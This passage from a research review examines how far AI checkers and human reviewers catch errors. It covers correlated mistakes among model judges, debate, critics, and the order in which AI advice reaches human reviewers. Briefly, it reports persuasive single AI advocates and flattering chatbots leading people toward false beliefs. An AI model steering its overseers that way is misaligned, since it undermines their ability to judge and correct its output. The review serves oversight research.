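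More unlabelled data can't remove this limit, because the same answers could be a shared error or a correct agreement, depending on which statement is true. The check therefore works worst on consistent checkers. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in their answers, depending on the dataset. It caught as few as 5% with probes, which had learned from both statements in each pair. A low result from the check could mean that two checkers share few errors or that they are consistently wrong together.

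On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models' answers supported were false for the median pair of models. The check could establish only 2% to 11% without labels. It also depends on well-formed opposites, because accepting both statements in a pair is not an error if both can be true.

Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by the lower of the two probes' confidence levels. In the least confident tenth, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. This ranking is useful for deciding what to recheck first, but it requires access to a model's internal activity and labelled examples to train the probes.

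A model can give the same wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, mostly collected by students, to difficult science and mathematics questions. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. An exploratory comparison found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least for the two smaller of the three Claude models.

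### The effective number of judges

People sometimes use a panel of models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

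A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges. Suppose that there are k judges, that each one's errors have variance σ², and that every pair has correlation r. Their average error contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ², all divided by k². Its variance is therefore σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

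n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.95, and an unlimited number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel got 72.0% right, and its best member got 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying the best member required knowing the answers. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

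Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators read differently. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Random sets of ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three datasets. That comparison somewhat overstates how independent people are, because Kohli drew a new set of labels for each item, so any one person's biases carry over less from item to item.

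Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped here either. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

The effective number summarises pairs of judges, and pairs do not determine how often a larger panel fails together. Suppose three checkers each accept 20 of 100 false claims, and every pair shares exactly four of them. All three correlations are zero, because two independent checkers would also be expected to share four (20% of 20). But if every pair shares the same four claims, all three checkers accept those four, while if each pair shares four different claims, there is no claim that all three accept.

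Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. On 17 of the problems (5.2%), every model was wrong. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%.

The effective number can also fail to reflect the value of a different kind of evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The effective number did not detectably change, but accuracy rose by 1.8 points. All of the gain came from cases where the judges had split four to three, because one vote cannot change any other result.

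Using only those tests and ignoring the judges was even more accurate, at 87.6% compared with 82.4% for the original panel. The tests had an advantage because they came from the same set used to determine which programs were correct. Still, running a program can expose an error even when every judge finds the program plausible.

### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Two large studies in 2025 found that they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that corrects for how often two models would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

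similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, and their answers are otherwise unrelated, both will be right on 49% of the questions. Both will be wrong on 9%, and in a third of those cases they will choose the same wrong option. Chance agreement is therefore 49% + 3% = 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, their agreement is 24 points above chance, out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

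*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher when both models were more accurate, even after adjusting for shared developers and other similarities. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, while sharing a developer added only 2 points.

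Models from different companies can also be closely related. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because models are much more likely to pick some wrong options than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating from all the other models how likely each question is to produce the same mistake. This helps to distinguish a special similarity between two models from a question that nearly all models get wrong in the same way. In either case, someone relying on the two models as checkers would miss the shared error.

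Mistakes in the answer key could also produce some of the trend. When the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. As models make fewer real errors, these questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

The causes of this trend are uncertain. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions made models only slightly more similar, so difficulty does not seem to explain it. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different internal design did not clearly make models more diverse. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that as models improve, their individual errors disappear faster than the errors they all share. It cites Kuai and colleagues (2026), who trace shared errors to overlapping training text, similar later training, and training one model on another's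 outputs.

Later results show that AI systems' errors are often strongly correlated, but they do not show that the correlation keeps rising. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting may exaggerate the similarity between AI systems, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is also inexact because the human figures come from other questions.

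*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from ten models that answered 62 questions. The errors of the two best, a Claude and a Gemini model, had a correlation of only 0.12. The weaker models' errors correlated at 0.84 on average, even after adjusting for question difficulty. This shows that two strong models need not fail on the same questions, though it is only one pair on a small test.

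Shared errors could become rarer even if the trend continues. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2. By the formula, both accept 7.2%. If their successors each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, both accept only 2.6%. But the second successor exposes less than half of the first one's errors, compared with 64% for the earlier pair. A second checker thus adds less to a good model than to a poor one, although the better pair is more reliable overall.

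### From fixed questions to open-ended review

Nearly all of these correlations come from tasks that give the model a claim to judge or a list of possible answers. A model reviewing a report has to find the wrong figures, missing steps and doubtful assumptions on its own. Two models could miss the same error because both accept a false claim, or because neither checked that paragraph closely.

Chen shows that question format can change how often every model fails. On 79 graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one model chose the right answer to each question. When the same questions came without options, every model was wrong on ten of them, or 12.7%. Multiple choice can hide questions that no model can answer, because with many models and only four options, at least one is likely to guess correctly. However, the 12.7% doesn't measure how often models agree on a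 wrong answer, since models that write their own answers can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement would alert a reviewer.

Checking another model's work may also be harder than judging fixed claims. The errors left in a model's work are often ones it failed to detect, so a similar model may be especially likely to accept them. Goel and colleagues found some evidence for this when nine models judged written answers without a key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

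Song's experiment comes closest to open-ended review. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by Claude and another company's model shared 37% to 46%. This suggests that a different model reviews the work somewhat differently. But overlap also depends on how many problems each reviewer reports, and planted errors may differ from the errors a model makes itself.

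A person could measure the overlap on their own kind of work by giving two models documents with known errors and counting the errors that both miss. The sample would have to be large, because at an actual false-agreement rate of 4.2%, 50 known errors would yield only about two shared misses, too few to compare pairs of models. Even 500 would yield about 21, give or take four or five.

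## Does AI questioning or criticism make human reviewers more accurate?

An AI assistant can give a reviewer a verdict, explain it, show evidence, criticise the work, ask a question or argue for both sides, but the reviewer still has to decide what to do with its output. Experiments on such help often don't distinguish between whether the reviewer notices an error, whether she changes her decision, and whether she is right at the end. These outcomes can differ because a reviewer who notices that the assistant is wrong should usually keep her own answer, and one who changes her answer may be giving up a correct one.

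### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of help on the same fact-checking task. People recruited online judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, and could search the web. An AI assistant had already researched each sentence and given a verdict. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its verdict was right 60.5% of the time. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people, each saw a different part of the assistant's output or none of it.

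People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only search results and relevant quotations, shown without any reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy significantly, to 73.3% (p = .023). Splitting the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right helps explain this, even though some groups never saw that verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
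|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the verdict whether it was right or wrong. Seeing both raised accuracy by about 15 points on the 60% of sentences where the verdict was right, so a fall of about 22 points on the other 40% would cancel the gain. If the verdict had been right 90% of the time, the same effects would have produced a net gain of about 11 points. Hiding the verdict therefore makes most sense when the assistant is often wrong.

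Two other experiments found mixed effects from explanations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong advice, but highlighting parts of the text did not. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending using an AI model's recommendations. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice.

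An explanation may be more useful if it addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people. Some explanations contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make, while others only justified the AI's choice. The contrasting explanations improved people's skill, so they made better decisions later without the AI. They neither improved nor reduced accuracy while people had the AI's help.

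Even showing evidence stopped helping once raters had more practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, average unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations and search results no longer produced a significant gain, and the full output, which included a verdict and confidence score, now reduced accuracy. Perhaps the quotations had mainly made up for poor searching, and the raters had since become better at it.

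People can also misread evidence that they find themselves. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers from GPT-4 and became more confident in them after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They may have looked mainly for evidence that supported the answers, as Wason's students did. In the fact-checking experiment, the assistant chose the quotations for people, which may be one reason the results were better.

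### Cited evidence in court files

A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. At the main court in Los Angeles, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for one in debt cases. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

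They built an assistant that judges whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements, gives a short explanation, and highlights the supporting passages in the original files. They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review twelve cases each, with or without the assistant. Accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, and the average time per requirement was 25.9% lower. Time savings were significant for five of the seven requirements, ranging from 24% to 34%.

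The published rates for each requirement imply roughly these totals across the 204 reviews in each group:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Valid items wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 143 | 76 |

About nine-tenths of the reduction in errors thus came from fewer false alarms. The court seems to make the opposite error. In a random sample of 92 requests, it rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. An assistant that mainly stops students from rejecting valid cases might do less for court staff, who rarely reject any. On the other hand, the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so hurried staff may miss defects that the students found unaided.

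Averaged over the seven requirements, the students scored about 88% alone and 94% with the assistant. The assistant alone scored about 93%, so the students could have achieved much of the gain by simply accepting its verdicts. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but unaided students got slightly more of those items right. The citations may have helped people catch mistakes, but no group received the verdicts without citations, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed.

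This result is compatible with the fact-checking experiment, where verdicts did not help. The court assistant was right about 93% of the time, while the fact-checking assistant was right on only 60.5% of the difficult sentences, so accepting a verdict is a much better policy with the court assistant.

### Noticing an AI error and revising a rating

The court study mainly measured whether people's final answers were right. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured noticing errors and revising ratings separately. EduPanel is an AI system that rates teaching videos on a scale from 1 to 5. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated twelve videos on ten aspects each, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the scores with wrong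 ones at least two points away from the original, and 26 of these planted errors passed the researchers' later checks.

Experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often: 55% of those that differed from the original score by four points, compared with 29% of those that differed by two. The 10% false-alarm rate would be more of a problem if errors were rare. If only 5% of the system's scores were wrong, experts would rightly disagree with 2.2% of all scores and wrongly disagree with 9.5%, so fewer than one in five disagreements would be justified.

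Experts changed their ratings at least as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. This is more worrying than Dong and colleagues' conclusion that experts often recognise a faulty output without changing their own rating, which is not a failure in itself. The experts had already rated each video, and anyone who had rated it correctly should have kept that rating after seeing a wrong AI score.

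It is unclear how many of these changes did harm. Dong and colleagues state that 17% of "revised ratings" for planted errors moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. If this means 17% of the roughly 66 ratings that experts changed, most changes did not follow the error. If it means 17% of all 312 second-round ratings, most changes did.

When the AI score was correct, all the revisions fell on 19% of the items. Judging by the total number of revisions, about nine in ten experts changed their rating on those items. Perhaps EduPanel had pointed out something that was easy to verify. In one video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. EduPanel flagged the error, although all twelve experts had accepted the explanation in the first round. One of them had commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it, and a correction like this addresses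 ignorance rather than fixation.

The ratings became somewhat more accurate. On the items without planted errors, the average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had read EduPanel's comments, which could have favoured ratings that moved towards EduPanel. When the reference scores were based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may also have come from practice.

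Groups, too, can notice more information but use it less well when deciding. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an AI facilitator helped groups choose between candidates, supporting either the group as a whole or its members individually. Helping the whole group brought out more information about the best candidate. In half of those groups, two or three members had access to all of that candidate's exceptional qualities. Yet the groups whose members had individual help were better at turning more limited knowledge into the right decision. Measuring the facilitator by how much information it brought out would therefore have favoured whole-group help, even though those groups made poorer use of the information.

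### Criticism and false alarms

An AI critic lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. Early studies mainly measured what people noticed. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that evaluators in earlier research found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. That figure does not measure how many false criticisms they accepted.

In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model it had trained to criticise code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between thoroughness and invented problems. A critic that reports more possible faults tends to find more real ones, but also raises more false alarms for someone to check. Finding more faults therefore does not by itself show that a critic improves the final work.

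False alarms do most harm when people act on them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who marked brief arousals in sleep recordings with AI help. Some accepted events that the AI had marked by mistake. The experts usually did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual events, although some who used the AI as a final check did better at counting them. The median expert closed about 46% of the gap between their own markings and the AI's, but individuals ranged from 10% to 78%.

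In Song's 2026 review experiment, other companies' models raised nearly four false alarms per review, but the experiment did not test what a human reviewer would have done with the models' lists. Its results can't safely be combined with EduPanel's detection rates, because doubting a score and verifying a criticism are different tasks.

In a later approach, people judge a model's criticism instead of the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems from China's college entrance examination. A small Qwen model's answers were right 46.1% of the time. People who assessed those answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who judged the model's own criticisms of them were right 56.3% of the time. People also became more confident in some of the later rounds. These results are encouraging, but judging criticisms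 instead of answers added only about three percentage points, and accuracy alone does not show how often a misleading criticism changed a correct judgement.

### Two opposed arguments

An AI system can also argue for each of two answers and let a person choose, in the hope that a false argument will be easier to recognise next to a true one. Michael and colleagues (2023) compared judges of such debates with judges who heard a single "consultant" defend an assigned answer, which was right half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same comparison and found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

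Debate looks better when compared with a consultant than it would when compared with an ordinary assistant. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, someone who always trusts it will be right half the time. The same person would be right 75% of the time with an assistant that chooses its own answer and is right that often. Debate's advantage over the consultant shows that it protects people from a misleading advocate, but not that it is more useful than ordinary AI advice.

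*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports one of the better results for debate. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing either a debate or a single AI consultant. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the consultant. The debate group finished about ten points higher, but it also started almost two points higher. Its 6.9-point gain is a better estimate of the debate's effect, although it includes any benefit of thinking about the claim a second time.

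Among people who held mainstream views about COVID-19, accuracy rose by 6.9 points after debate and fell by 7.5 after hearing the consultant. Much of debate's advantage here came from avoiding that drop. A single persuasive adviser led some people away from correct beliefs, and a flattering chatbot can similarly keep people believing false ones.

Recchia and colleagues used the fairer baseline in their first experiment. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered alone, then talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its answer was right on three of their four questions. Half the participants read a model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

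Participants who read both arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who saw no prepared arguments, but the difference was not significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by copying it. Reading the arguments made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, this improved accuracy when the model was wrong. It also made people less inclined to accept the model's answer when it was right, which would explain why the overall benefit was small or absent.

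The experiment also shows that people can sometimes reach the right answer by questioning an AI that is wrong. The model's answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants still reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 40 of those 72, they had drawn out contradictions, combined what they learned from asking in different ways, or both. This resembles refuting a respondent from their own beliefs, with the person as questioner. In another 20, however, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so participants did not always need good questioning to recover.

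The fact-checking study also tested a simpler form of debate, in which people saw two full AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Their accuracy was about the same as with no help, and the difference was not significant either when the assistant's usual verdict was right or when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both outputs. Showing only quotations worked significantly better. Opposing arguments may help little when people cannot tell which side has the better evidence.

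Debate can also strengthen whatever the judge already believes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers gave correct beliefs to some Claude Sonnet 4 judges and false beliefs to others. Depending on the version, debate raised accuracy by 2.0 or 7.6 points among judges with correct beliefs and lowered it by 5.1 or 9.1 points among those with false beliefs. The paper's title contrasts AI models with humans, so this pattern may not apply to human judges. The results do show that an average effect near zero can hide harm to the judges who most need correction.

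### An AI devil's advocate

A language model can also challenge a group without defending a complete case of its own. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They received recommendations from a separate AI model that was right on 66% of its test cases. The researchers had trained it on biased data, and it was right on only 48% of cases involving Black defendants with few earlier crimes.

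A second AI system, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, acted as devil's advocate in four of the five conditions. It challenged either the recommendation or the group's majority opinion. In each case, it either asked critical questions only at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

Only the version of the devil's advocate that challenged the recommendation throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = .047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared four versions with groups that had no devil's advocate, and one such result could easily arise by chance. None of the versions significantly changed how often groups followed wrong recommendations, which is the main problem a devil's advocate should address.

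The groups with the highest accuracy felt least successful. Their members also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 among people without a devil's advocate). The persistent challenges may have made them aware of how little they knew, or may just have irritated them. Some participants complained that the devil's advocate repeated itself or asked about information they did not have.

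An AI critic may still help people who would otherwise keep quiet. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested one in groups whose members had unequal power. A junior member reported feeling less alone in disagreeing. But junior members described the effect on decisions as subtle, and one doubted it was worth the effort. Relieving social pressure is valuable, but it does not necessarily make decisions more accurate.

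### Is it the question or the information in it?

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether questions from an AI improve people's judgement. In the experiment, 204 people judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some had no help, some received explanations from an AI system, and others received questions based on information relevant to the system's judgement. Those who received questions recognised flawed statements better than either of the other groups. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also increased people's desire to check other sources.

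The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of asking, because turning an explanation into a question keeps much of its content. But only the explanations came with recommendations, so withholding a verdict may have mattered as much as asking a question. The system was also always correct, so people who made mistakes after seeing its recommendations must have rejected good advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether questions would help people reject bad advice, or whether a misguided question would lead them to a wrong answer.

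The reported gain was also specific to flawed statements. A question may just make people suspicious. If it led them to reject ten percentage points more of all statements, their accuracy would rise by ten points on flawed statements and fall by ten on valid ones. With equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy would not change. To show that questions improve judgement, a study would therefore also need to report how accuracy changed on valid statements.

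Later work by members of the same group concerns learning more than immediate accuracy. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. An AI system tried to change their minds when they were wrong. Accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the assisted sessions, but unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. The researchers had removed the items that the system misclassified, so the assisted gains came with an AI that was always right. All participants used the AI, so the study cannot rule out that declining effort contributed to the later fall.

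MIT News reported in 2026 that guided questions from the AI were associated with better unaided detection later, although they slowed people down during the conversation. This does not show that the questions caused the improvement, because everyone used the same persuasive system and the style of each conversation depended partly on what the participant wrote. People who were more willing to think things through may have prompted the system to ask more questions.

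Microsoft's design guidance, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends placing questions beside AI output, based on the 2023 experiment. It also warns that measures against excessive trust can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users. That caution seems right, because none of these experiments separates the effect of questioning from the effect of the information in the questions. The devil's advocate that took part throughout the discussion asked more questions, but it also corrected misunderstandings, and another interactive version once reminded a group that a defendant was 21, not a juvenile.

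To isolate the effect of questioning, an experiment would give reviewers the same hint in three forms: a question, a statement, and a highlighted passage with no comment. No version would include a verdict, and the hints would cover both sound and faulty work. The highlighted passage is needed because quotations alone improved fact-checking. If it helped reviewers as much as the question did, the benefit would come from knowing where to look.

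## How should AI checks and human review be combined?

Anyone who adds an AI check to human review has to decide who judges the work first, what each reviewer sees of the other's opinion, and how to settle disagreements. These choices matter because a human reviewer who knows that the AI found no problems may read the work less carefully.

### When a second check makes review worse

Suppose that 100 outputs are wrong. A human reviewer working alone misses 30 of them, and an AI checker misses 40. The AI goes first, and the human then reviews everything, knowing what it flagged. If she catches all 60 of the flagged errors, the result depends on the other 40:

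- If she still misses 30% of them, 12 errors get through.
- If the AI's approval makes her miss 60% of them, 24 get through.
- If it makes her miss 75% of them, 30 get through, the same as without the AI. Above 75%, adding the AI makes review worse.

The break-even point is her miss rate working alone divided by the AI's miss rate (0.3/0.4). An AI that misses fewer errors than she does can't make things worse here. If it missed only 20 and she approved everything it passed, 20 errors would get through instead of 30.

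The figure of 12 assumes that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated. With an error correlation of 0.3, the false-agreement formula gives about 19, so she would miss 47% of the 40 errors the AI missed, even if its approval had no effect on her. The example also assumes that she accepts every correct flag. If she dismisses one in ten, six more errors get through, and the break-even point falls from 75% to 60%.

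False alarms also take time to check and can lead the reviewer to spoil correct outputs. Suppose there are also 900 correct outputs, and the AI flags 10% of them. At five minutes each, the 90 false alarms take seven and a half hours to check. If the reviewer wrongly accepts one in ten, she spoils nine correct outputs. Catching 18 more errors may justify the extra time and the spoiled outputs, but catching only six more does not, and six is the gain if the AI's approval makes her miss 60%.

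Experiments suggest that AI advice can influence people this strongly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. On the meals where it was wrong, people without AI missed the right ingredient 51% of the time, compared with 92% for people who saw its suggestion and explanation. The same proportional rise would take the miss rate of the reviewer in the example from 30% to 54%, and about 22 errors would get through. This estimate is an inference, because the participants saw a specific wrong suggestion, which may be more misleading than the absence of a flag.

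### Who should judge first?

Buçinca and colleagues also tested three ways of making people think before following the AI. Some people had to decide before seeing its suggestion and could then revise their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
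| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing measures more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong but hardly changed it overall. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so accuracy on those meals must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have become less willing to follow the AI in general, rather than better at telling when it was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from an experiment on predicting rearrest. The three measures did not differ significantly, so the meal experiment can't show whether deciding first is better than just having to wait.

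More direct tests of order also find that early advice has more influence. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements and saw advice from a supposed AI that was right about two cases and wrong about the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before giving their own judgement. Part of this effect comes from the design, because advice cannot influence a judgement already given. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, people also relied less on wrong AI advice if they had made a provisional judgement first.

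Deciding before seeing an AI's answer does not remove the AI's influence, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates before seeing an AI's, then moved about halfway towards it on average. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

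When the AI is very accurate, seeing its answer first may be better than answering before seeing it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors that compared two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4 on diagnostic cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored nearly 90%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

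The AI's answers also depended on the order. When the doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI was not given a doctor's answers, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. Running the AI in a separate session that contains only the case, then comparing the two opinions, should avoid this problem, but Everett and colleagues did not test it.

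Reviewers should also record their doubts before seeing the AI's advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%, or from 39% to 7% when money was at stake. A review process that relies on people to refer difficult cases to a specialist could stop working if they see a confident AI answer first. The study measured the drop in "I don't know" answers, but the effect on referrals is an inference.

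There is good direct evidence that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but not that it makes their final decisions more accurate. Judging first makes most sense when the AI is often wrong, or when the reviewer's knowledge of the material is more reliable than the AI's output.

### What if two AI opinions conflict?

Giving human reviewers a second AI opinion may not make them more accurate. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second opinions in three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When everyone saw a second opinion on every review, they followed the first AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to other people or to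 another AI model.

A disagreement between two AIs doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose that one AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a second is right on 70, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on about 38 questions, and the first would be right on 24 of those. A reviewer who switched to the second opinion at every disagreement would correct 14 errors and introduce 24. But those 38 questions include 14 of the first AI's 20 errors, so they are good candidates for gathering further evidence.

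In the third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who did followed wrong advice less often without rejecting more good advice, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is promising but weaker, because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't.

People may also respond to agreement more than to disagreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who could see that two AI assessments based on different kinds of data agreed followed the advice more. Seeing disagreement did not change their decisions, even though it helped indicate when the AI was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams with two AI helpers treated agreement between the helpers as a sign of reliability. When one helper confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time.

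Showing reviewers two verdicts side by side is therefore risky, because it may mainly make them more confident when both verdicts are wrong. When the verdicts conflict, it is probably better to send the reviewer back to the source, data or calculation that could settle the disagreement. This is an inference from the arithmetic and from the finding that quotations helped fact-checkers more than verdicts did.

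### Are people and AI together better than either alone?

The largest body of evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision.

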